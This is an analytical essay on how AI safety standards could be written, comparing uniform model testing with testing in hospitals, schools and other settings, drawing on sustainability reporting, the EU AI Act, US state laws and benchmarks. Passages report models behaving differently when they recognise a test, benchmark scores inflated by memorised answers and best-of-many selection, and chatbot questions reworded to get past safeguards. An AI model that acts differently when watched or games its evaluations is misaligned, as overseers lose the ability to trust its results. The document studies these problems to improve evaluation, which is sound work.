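Companies can also try to keep a topic off the list. Du's *Comments that Count* (2026) studied letters about proposed American rules on corporate governance (how companies are run and how shareholders control managers). The securities regulator was more likely to cite letters from listed companies in its final rules and to make the changes they wanted, particularly changes that favoured managers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025) reports that companies' letters received 70% more citations than academics' and that companies had more influence when a rule had greater consequences for governance.

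A company that influences a rule is not necessarily gaming it, because it may have had better arguments. But when the regulator cited a company's letter and made a change that favoured managers, the company's share price tended to fall, apparently because its investors thought the change would hurt them.

The study concerns governance rules, so it shows that companies also lobby successfully over general rules. Tailored lists may be easier to influence because each topic affects fewer companies and, as the ISSB's consultations showed, few outsiders know enough to answer those companies. Kulik and Dobler (2023) examined who commented on the ISSB's first two drafts, but commenting on a draft doesn't mean influencing it. We lack evidence that companies have lobbied a particular topic off a SASB list, and we lack a similar study of AI standards.

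### Training for the test

A uniform standard makes every developer take the same test, which gives them all a reason to prepare for it. The test stops being useful once preparation raises the score more than it improves the model.

SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen without anyone cheating. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from public open-source projects. For each problem, a model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. Automatic tests that the model cannot see check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an older set, and developers routinely published their scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped publishing its scores.

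Many of the problems were still faulty. OpenAI examined 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the full set of 500. Some tests accepted only a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features the description had not asked for. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

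Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because developers train them on the same public projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem over as many as 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

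The research group Epoch AI also marks the benchmark as flawed. If a uniform standard had required the benchmark, developers would have had to keep publishing their scores until somebody amended the standard. A published safety test could fail in the same way. If a model had been trained on the test's skin photographs and their diagnoses, it could score well for every skin tone and still misdiagnose new patients.

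Models now often recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so problems that a test misses may also be harder to catch later.

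### Publishing the best of many attempts

Developers can also raise a score by choosing which attempt to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let developers test several private versions of a model at once, without having to release them or reveal whose they were. Meta tested versions this way just before releasing its Llama 4 models.

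Testing many versions of a model may be common among the leading developers. On 4 March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 each reached the top of the ranking. The researchers argue that a developer is unlikely to take first place twice in one week unless it tests many versions, and their simulations showed that such testing could produce rapid changes at the top.

A developer that tests more versions of a model is more likely to get a high score by luck. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 15 points above the versions' true level. A safety test with a pass mark has the same weakness. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits ten such versions has a 65% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are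 independent.

Trying several versions is a normal part of building a model, but it becomes gaming when the developer publishes the best score as if it were the only one. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so evidence from it does not show that developers game safety tests this way.

### Boilerplate and neglected risks

Broad questions put to every company invite generic answers. SASB's *New Report is First to Benchmark Sustainability Disclosures in SEC Filings* gives figures for American annual reports, mostly from 2015. According to CFO's coverage, SASB graded disclosure in 713 filings as none, boilerplate, company-specific text, or metrics. Companies disclosed something in 81% of cases, but more than 53% used boilerplate and fewer than 24% gave metrics. SASB was promoting its own metrics at the time, so it had a reason to grade strictly.

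SASB checked companies' securities filings against its industry-specific topics and found that companies still wrote boilerplate, because securities law let them choose their own words. Tailoring topics to an industry therefore does little to prevent vague answers unless the standard also prescribes what to measure. The first Hiroshima reports had the same weakness.

Companies may also neglect whatever the standard leaves out, as Göttsche and colleagues found with SASB's tailored lists. A uniform list would leave the same gap in every sector. If all developers had to test whether their models help with chemical weapons, but not whether doctored photographs fool them, the retailer might struggle to find any model whose developer had worked on its problem. There is no evidence that AI developers have moved safety work from untested risks to tested ones.

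### Which remedies close which routes

Standard-setters have four main remedies. The table gives a rough judgement of what each could do if someone enforced it well:

| Route | Explained omissions | Outside audit | Hidden or rotating tests | Third-party classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a lenient industry or disclaiming a use | partly | partly | no | mostly |
| Calling a risk immaterial | partly | mostly | no | partly |
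| Lobbying over the list | no | no | no | no |
| Training for a known test | no | no | mostly | no |
| Publishing the best of many attempts | no | mostly | no | no |
| Boilerplate | no | partly | no | no |
| Neglecting untested risks | no | no | partly | no |

Making companies explain omissions, as GRI does for topics on its sector lists, is the least burdensome of the four. It gives others a stated reason they can challenge. The EU's register of exempted systems could work this way, but how well depends on what the simplified entries contain. A regulator can start an investigation from a system's name alone, but a patients' group would also need to know why the provider thinks the notes for emergency nurses are harmless. Explanations can also become boilerplate, since "this system performs a preparatory task" would fit hundreds of products.

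An auditor can test the explanation against the facts, for example by watching how nurses use the notes. An auditor with access to a developer's records could also count how many versions the developer tested and check that it reported all the results. But companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Auditors check a report against the standard, so they have no reason to object when the report leaves out a risk that the standard omits. An audit also cannot catch gaming that leaves the figures accurate. If Rock of Ages really got 50.7% of its sales from mining, an auditor would have approved the number.

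The first draft of the EU AI Act relied heavily on companies checking their own systems. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) found the draft somewhat circular, because an internal check was enough for certain systems if they complied with the Act, but a provider could not know whether its system complied until it had done the check. The draft's safeguards included a signed declaration, penalties, and a duty to monitor systems after release and report serious incidents. Monitoring is particularly useful because it can reveal harm that both the company and an auditor missed. At least one American state has gone further by requiring outside audits of large developers.

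Hidden tests address the problem that ruined SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately, and cites its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the answers. It admits that this takes a lot of resources. Outsiders cannot check a secret test that a developer runs on its own models, so an independent body could hold the questions and replace some each year. Scores from different years would then be harder to compare, unless the body also ran older models on the new questions.

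Even if the tests are secret, a developer can submit ten versions and publish the best result, so the testing body would have to limit attempts or publish every score. The body could also discourage developers from neglecting some risks by choosing at random which ones to test. But if it tested five of 25 risks each year, a developer that ignored one of the 25 would have about a 51% chance of not being tested on it for three years. That is a weak deterrent for grave risks, so the body should test those every year.

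If a third party classifies a company, the company can't choose which list applies to it. SASB's *Find your industry* assigns each of tens of thousands of listed companies to one primary industry, and a company that disagrees can ask for a review. But the assignment is not binding, because the company still decides which standards to use.

Companies could game a binding assignment too. The companies that Chen and colleagues studied could not choose their industry freely, but some got around the rule by moving their sales past the cutoff. A standard-setter could reduce the reward for this by applying the list for every sizeable part of a company's business. The retailer would then have to report its delivery emissions whether the website brought in 40% or 60% of its sales. Some companies would probably keep a business just below the minimum size, but they would hide less that way.

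For a general-purpose model, the classification could depend on what people use it for, whatever the terms of service say. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations were about medical symptoms, its developer would have to report on health risks. The developer would count the conversations itself, so an auditor would need to check how it decided which ones were medical.

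## The case for testing every general-purpose model in the same way

Developers should test every general-purpose model for some risks in the same way before release, whichever sectors they plan to sell to. They can count medical conversations only after release, when anyone who wants help with a weapon can also use the model. This argument for uniform testing has four premises.

Some of a model's dangerous capabilities are present in every sector that uses it. Suppose a retailer and a hospital both build chatbots on the same language model, and the model can help someone make a virus more contagious. Both chatbots would have that capability, though neither company wants it. A retail standard would probably not cover virology, and a health care standard might cover only the advice that patients receive.

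A developer also cannot foresee every use that customers will find for a model that can write, program and read images. A rule that required developers to test only for the sectors they sell to would miss the unforeseen uses.

Harms that fall on outsiders are not material to any one sector's companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, or $100,000 for each of 1,000 companies that use the model. A large company would not bother to report that amount, and the victims would bear most of it anyway. Each company could correctly decide that the risk is immaterial to its investors, and nobody would report it.

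Finally, choosing between models requires testing them in the same way. A bank cannot rank two models if one developer tested its model with multiple-choice questions and the other with written answers. Peter Mattson, the founder of the AI benchmarking group MLCommons, said in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) that companies putting AI into their products "have no standardized way of evaluating product safety".

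This argument is compatible with extra tests for hospitals or banks, as long as they come on top of a set that every developer has to run.

### The EU's duties for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act applies similar reasoning to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" (the companies that build on, sell or use the model). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it.

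Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack. Unlike the Act's rules on high-risk uses, these duties do not depend on the customer's sector.

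A developer can show that it meets them by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, or it can propose another adequate method. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Every developer that signs it must assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes an attack or accident easier or more destructive.
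- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. It first lists risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using past incidents, information about similar models and anything relevant from the Commission's AI Office. To decide which of these risks are systemic, it then considers the nature and sources of each one, such as whether the harm would be hard to reverse, which tools the model can use and how many people use it.

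This procedure is broader than the list of four, but it would probably still miss the hospital's problem. Suppose the skin cancer model were adapted from a very large general-purpose model. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, so the developer should at least consider it. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and small, old models also misread photographs of darker skin. The developer could reasonably conclude that the risk is serious but not systemic.

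For each systemic risk, the developer develops scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain which levels are acceptable. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a margin for error. Qualified outsiders must normally test the model too.

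The Code requires these tests to cover the same subjects, but developers choose their own methods, provided these are at least "state-of-the-art", and set their own levels. Two developers could test for biological risk with different questions and both comply. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary, so a hospital may not see the details it needs to compare two models.

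Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it, so it could run the same test on every model itself. It can also order changes and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions.

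### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier" models, which their laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. California's SB 53 was the first of these laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that it followed a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

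All three laws concern "catastrophic risk" and define it almost identically. AGORA's copy of SB 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

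That definition is narrow. If a model's mistakes delayed the diagnoses of 500 cancer patients and all of them died, the deaths would not count, because misreading a photograph is not one of the three things the definition covers. Manipulating voters would not count either, although harmful manipulation is on the EU's list.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
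| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | from 1 January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 | from 1 January 2028 |
| Public report on each new model | yes | yes | yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit (large developers) | no | no | from 1 January 2028 |

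A safety framework explains how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, what level of capability it considers dangerous, and what it does when a model reaches that level. The public report gives basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

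New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more than California's law, since a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Large developers must also register with the state and renew every two years. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

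Illinois has the same maximum fines and a yearly registration. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the main difference is its audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its framework, and the law does not prescribe any test that the framework must include. The dates are also slightly awkward, because in 2027 large developers will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028, although California already requires one.

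Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model for the states. The model is common in that developers have to write about the same subjects. California's legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the law lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finds that they had a similar overall structure but often differed in their terms, their processes and how the companies applied them. The laws therefore do something to make developers look for dangers that affect everyone, but they do much less to help a bank choose between two models.

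### AILuminate, a common benchmark

MLCommons' AILuminate is closer to what the bank needs, because it gives every chatbot the same test. MLCommons launched version 1.0 in December 2024 with more than 24,000 prompts that were new to the tested models. Each prompt is designed to elicit a harmful answer in one of the 12 categories named in *AILuminate*, the paper on version 1.0. Four categories cover violent, nonviolent and sexual crimes, and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight cover indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, hatred of particular groups, sexual content, defamation, breaches of privacy, violations of intellectual property, and specialised advice about health, money, the law or elections.

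An evaluator that combines several open safety tools decides whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules. MLCommons then turns the number of violations into one of five grades. Four of them depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference system. If the reference system gave violating answers to 2% of 24,000 prompts, an invented figure, the grades would work like this:

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in this example |
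|---|---|---|
| Excellent | less than 0.1% of answers | fewer than 24 |
| Very Good | less than half the reference system's number | 24 to 239 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's number | 240 to 720 |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times | 721 to 1,440 |
| Poor | more than 3 times | more than 1,440 |

A chatbot with 400 violating answers would get a Good. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference system that gave only 120, the same chatbot would get a Poor. Grades based on different reference systems are not comparable, even if the prompts stay the same.

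An overall grade can also hide where the failures are. Suppose each category has 2,000 prompts and two chatbots both give 480 violating answers. One fails on 40 prompts in every category. The other fails only on specialised advice, where it gives a violating answer 24% of the time. Both get an overall grade of Good, but a hospital should avoid the second, so it needs the results for each category.

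Version 1.1 also has 12 categories. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says the benchmark is meant to inform buyers, standard-setters and policymakers as well as developers. Like version 1.0, version 1.1 tests only single exchanges, in which a person writes one prompt and the chatbot answers once. MLCommons therefore leaves out hazards that appear only over a longer conversation or many interactions, and it counts bias among them. Results are available in English and French. The chatbot benchmark would not reveal the hospital's problem with darker skin or the retailer's with doctored images. MLCommons has since begun work on images and on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

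### One weak deployment is enough

The risk from a capability depends on the product, even though the model may bring the same capability to each one. The retailer can limit its chatbot to questions about orders. A model that is good at hacking can do less damage if it has no internet access and cannot run programs. The Code accounts for this by listing the model's tools, the degree of human oversight and the number of users as possible sources of risk. On this view, testing the model alone overstates the danger in some products and understates it in others.

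Uniform testing for weapons risks is still well justified, because an attacker can choose which product to use. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on the same model, and each has a 99.9% chance of blocking dangerous questions reliably. If their safeguards fail independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one product is open to attack. Testing once whether the underlying model is dangerous makes more sense than relying on all 1,000 companies to have protected it properly.

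This reasoning does not extend to every risk. Another company's badly protected chatbot does not make a patient with darker skin worse off. That patient is affected by how the model performs on the hospital's own photographs, so a weakness in another model is no reason to test every model for skin cancer.

### Unforeseen uses and ageing lists

Developers know more about how people will use their models than the argument suggests. They have sales plans, customers and, if they run the model on their own computers, records of what people ask it. The Code requires them to describe the model's past and expected uses, and to test it with tools and software similar to those in its expected uses. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend tailoring risk assessments to a model's expected applications.

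But people also use models in ways the developer didn't expect, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may never learn about those uses. The Code requires an updated report if the model's use changes materially. That helps only if the developer notices the change, so some tests still need to be independent of the developer's predictions.

A fixed list of tests can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Tests also become less useful over time, as SWE-bench Verified did. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, which is very slow for AI. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

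The thresholds can also become outdated. Those experts expected the EU's systemic risk duties to cover only about 5 to 15 developers, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 calculations within a few years. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but it need not review the definition of catastrophic risk. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks as well. A law limited to the largest models would then miss them.

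A uniform rule can go out of date more slowly if it specifies the risk but not the method, as the Code does. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mostly with broad principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and making the rules more specific over time. They argue that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, despite having incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules.

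If every developer uses the newest method it knows, tests stay current, but their results are harder to compare, which weakens the argument that uniform testing helps buyers choose between models. A standard-setter could keep results comparable by publishing a new edition of a common test each year, while also requiring developers to look for new risks by their own methods. It would need enough experts to write a good test every year.

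### Harm to outsiders

The premise about outsiders depends on financial materiality. Under an impact or double materiality rule, harm to outsiders counts even if no company loses money. Lawsuits can also turn such harm into a cost for companies, as happened when a court allowed a case against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide to proceed. A standard for the technology sector could list the same dangers as the EU's Code without requiring anything from hospitals or retailers.

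But lawsuits leave a large gap, because a developer worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, no matter how much damage its model does. In the earlier example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage, its investors' expected loss is at most $10 million a year, a tenth of the expected damage to everyone. An impact materiality rule fixes this in principle, but if developers decide what to report, they may still leave out the worst risks, just as most of the developers that Saeri and colleagues studied left out misalignment.

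The idea of a technology standard is a better objection, but in practice it gives supporters of uniformity most of what they want. If a standard for developers requires the same weapons test for every general-purpose model, the test is uniform across the sectors that use them. The remaining disagreement is mainly about who should write the standard and for which readers. A body that writes standards for investors might drop a test that safety regulators consider essential.

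### What a general score can predict

A good score on a common test may be a poor guide to harm in use. A benchmark can at most estimate one term in the formula for expected harm, the rate of faulty or dangerous outputs. It leaves out exposure, reliance and severity. Suppose Model A gives a bad answer 1% of the time and Model B 2%. Staff at the hospital using A act on half of its bad answers, while careful checks at the hospital using B let through only a tenth. For every 10,000 answers, A then leads to 50 harmful decisions and B to 20, despite A's better score.

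The prompts are also unusual because they are designed to provoke bad answers. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of them, but only one in 1,000 ordinary conversations resembles any of them. It would then give a bad answer in about one in 100,000 conversations, or ten times a day if it had a million conversations a day. Nobody could calculate that rate from the score alone, because the score doesn't measure how people use the chatbot.

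Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good on AILuminate under normal conditions, but that every model tested became less safe when researchers used jailbreaks. A company that relied on the ordinary grade would overestimate how well its chatbot resists attackers. The report also describes recent studies in which training a model to do better on one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made it worse on others. A uniform test that leaves out bias could push developers towards less fair models.

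Mattson's comparison of AI testing with car testing suggests a reasonable reply. A crash test cannot predict how many people will die in a particular car, since that depends on drivers and roads, but it helps buyers compare cars. Similarly, a common test can rule out models that fail badly and give a hospital a starting point for its own tests. This reply works only if the test measures something the buyer cares about. A common test for weapons measures a danger to everybody, but a general score for medical advice may reflect mistakes that the hospital's patients would never encounter. The jailbreak results are a reason to publish two common scores, one for ordinary use and one under attack.

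### The same model with different safeguards

A uniform test also has to specify what it is testing. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 automatically passes certain questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards removed. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Mythos 5's users include the American government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software.

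Suppose a regulator gives both products the same difficult biology test. With invented scores, the underlying model gets 80% and Opus 4.8 gets 40%:

| What the regulator tests | Questions passed to Opus 4.8 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 with its biology safeguards removed | none | 80% |
| Fable 5 with ordinary questions | 95% | 42% |
| Fable 5 with questions reworded to avoid the safeguards | 50% | 60% |

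All three scores are correct. The 42% describes what an ordinary user can get from Fable 5, though it comes mostly from Opus 4.8. The 60% describes what a clever attacker can get. The 80% describes what approved researchers can use, and what a thief who stole the underlying model could use. If one developer published its equivalent of the 42% and a competitor published its equivalent of the 80%, buyers might choose the more dangerous model.

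Anthropic reported that Fable 5 passes questions to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that its tests found no jailbreak that worked on everything. The 5% figure shows how rarely the safeguards affect ordinary users, but not how many dangerous questions get past them.

Supporters of uniform testing can answer that the rule should require testing in several configurations. The Code already requires much of this. A developer must describe each version it releases, including how the versions differ in safeguards and risks, and must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It must normally give some independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

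The American state laws are less clear. They require a new public report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. One developer might publish a new report when it removes a safeguard for selected customers, while another might decide that the model itself has not changed.

Even a developer that tests every version of a model it releases has not tested every version people will use. A hospital, for example, may add its own instructions, connect the model to patient records and train it further on local photographs. Those changes can make the model safer or more dangerous, and the developer may never see them.

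## The case for testing AI in the setting where it is used

Once a hospital has adapted a model in these ways, it may be the only organisation that can test the result. Supporters of deployment-specific testing think much the same is true of most AI systems, and their case rests on four claims. The same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. How often a model gives bad answers depends partly on who uses it and what they tell it. Whether a bad answer hurts anybody depends on checks and stakes the developer doesn't control. The deployer can observe and change these things, while the developer usually can't. If these claims are right, a standard should require tests in every setting where mistakes could be serious, and the results should help decide what is material there.

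### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that most questions about AI safety cannot be answered without specifying the setting. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful file or web page. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the malicious attachment or page. The model would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it never helps a phisher.

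Similarly, they argued that someone trying to build a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary biology, and that the hardest steps, such as obtaining materials and growing the organism, take place in a laboratory. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email. They allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

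The essay supports testing in hospitals less strongly than its title suggests, because it is mainly about misuse and leaves aside people who rely too much on a model's medical advice. Narayanan and Kapoor thought studying models made sense for that problem. O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or the deployment, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. The two positions are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor did not consider work on models useless.

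Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, extend the argument from misuse to unfair errors. They point out that models for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, are often more accurate on lighter skin because lighter-skinned patients dominate the training data. That fault is in the model, but other harm depends on how an organisation uses the output. Speech recognition software, for instance, makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. In a court, those mistakes could enter the official record and affect a judgment, whereas they would matter far less in somebody's private notes.

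Raman and colleagues would have deployers test their systems and disclose information about their users. Model suppliers would study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply.

### Chatbots with and without patients

A randomised trial led by Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi at Oxford provides striking evidence that users affect a model's error rate. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the trial had 1,298 participants in the UK and used ten medical scenarios. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used its normal resources, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

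| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group. They failed to identify conditions more than 65% of the time, compared with about 5% for the models alone. A hospital that estimated harm from the models' own scores would have greatly underestimated it.

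The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often didn't know which details the model needed, that small changes in wording could produce very different answers, and that many answers mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart. Mahdi compares AI systems to new medicines and wants developers to test them with diverse, real users before release.

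The table also gives one reason to test models on their own. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose a correct course of action in only 56.3% of cases, and a test without patients would have revealed that weakness.

The measured gap may also be out of date, because all three models are now old and a newer one may be better at asking for missing details. Even this trial differed from the setting in which people would use the chatbot, because the participants were not ill and were acting out a written scenario. A frightened patient might give the model more information than they did, or less.

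*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start after the difficult part, when somebody has turned a patient's worries into a clear description. Doctors do this by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. The 2026 paper therefore tests whether a chatbot asks the key questions before it answers, and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. It runs the test with and without a short added instruction. A hospital could write such an instruction itself, so this kind of test can measure an improvement the deployer makes without changing the model.

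### A test with simulated patients

Trials with a thousand people are slow and expensive. *SIM-UT* (2026) is a cheaper, sector-specific evaluation that uses software to simulate patients. It tests chatbots for medical triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) in low- and middle-income countries. Its design is based on how people there write to these chatbots. Users may be confused or upset, and they may send a single misspelled word or a long message in a regional dialect, and then change the subject.

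The designers built simulated users with these habits and with circumstances drawn from real groups of patients. The simulated users talked, in several languages, with MedGemma, an open model with extra medical training, and with the general-purpose models ChatGPT and Claude. The conversations contained more than 5,000 turns by the simulated users, some of them deliberately difficult.

An invented case shows what this kind of testing adds to a normal benchmark. A benchmark question might state in clear English that a three-week-old baby has a temperature of 39 degrees, and ask what the parent should do. A simulated mother might write only "baby hot", then complain in another language about her own headache when the chatbot asks how old the baby is. A model that correctly identifies fever in a newborn as an emergency on the benchmark can still fail the simulated conversation if it turns to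 her headache and never asks about the baby's age again.

Simulated patients can reveal a chatbot's faults, but they can't show that it is safe with real patients. Bean and colleagues concluded that neither existing simulations nor benchmarks had predicted the problems they saw.

The form of a medical test can also change its result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds to a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study used clinician-written cases in a fixed format. The 2026 paper tested five leading models on 17 scenarios, once in that format and once as messages a patient might write. It concluded that the format affects how models behave, though it rejected the simple idea that natural conversation fixes the problem. A health care standard that only required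 hospitals to "test triage" would therefore produce figures that nobody could compare, just as a vague uniform standard would.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Education has more randomised trials of AI in use than most sectors. Three trials from 2026 gave very different results, shown in the table in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

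| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | study assistant built on GPT-4o |
| Use | in pairs, in lessons led by teachers | in daily remedial sessions | optional |
| Duration | eight weeks | two school years | one semester |
| Outcome | maths test by an outside firm | district's maths test | final course grade |
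| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomly chose half of 48 classrooms to use Gemini. Teachers set the goals for each lesson, put students in pairs with Gemini, and led a discussion afterwards. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and administered the tests. Students who were already good at maths gained more. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation (SD) below average gained only about 0.06 SD.

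That is close to the result in Tennessee, where the students were in remedial classes. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly assigned whole grades in 18 middle schools. The gains were similar to what other research would predict from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A benchmark could measure how well Khanmigo explains fractions, but not how seldom students ask it for help.

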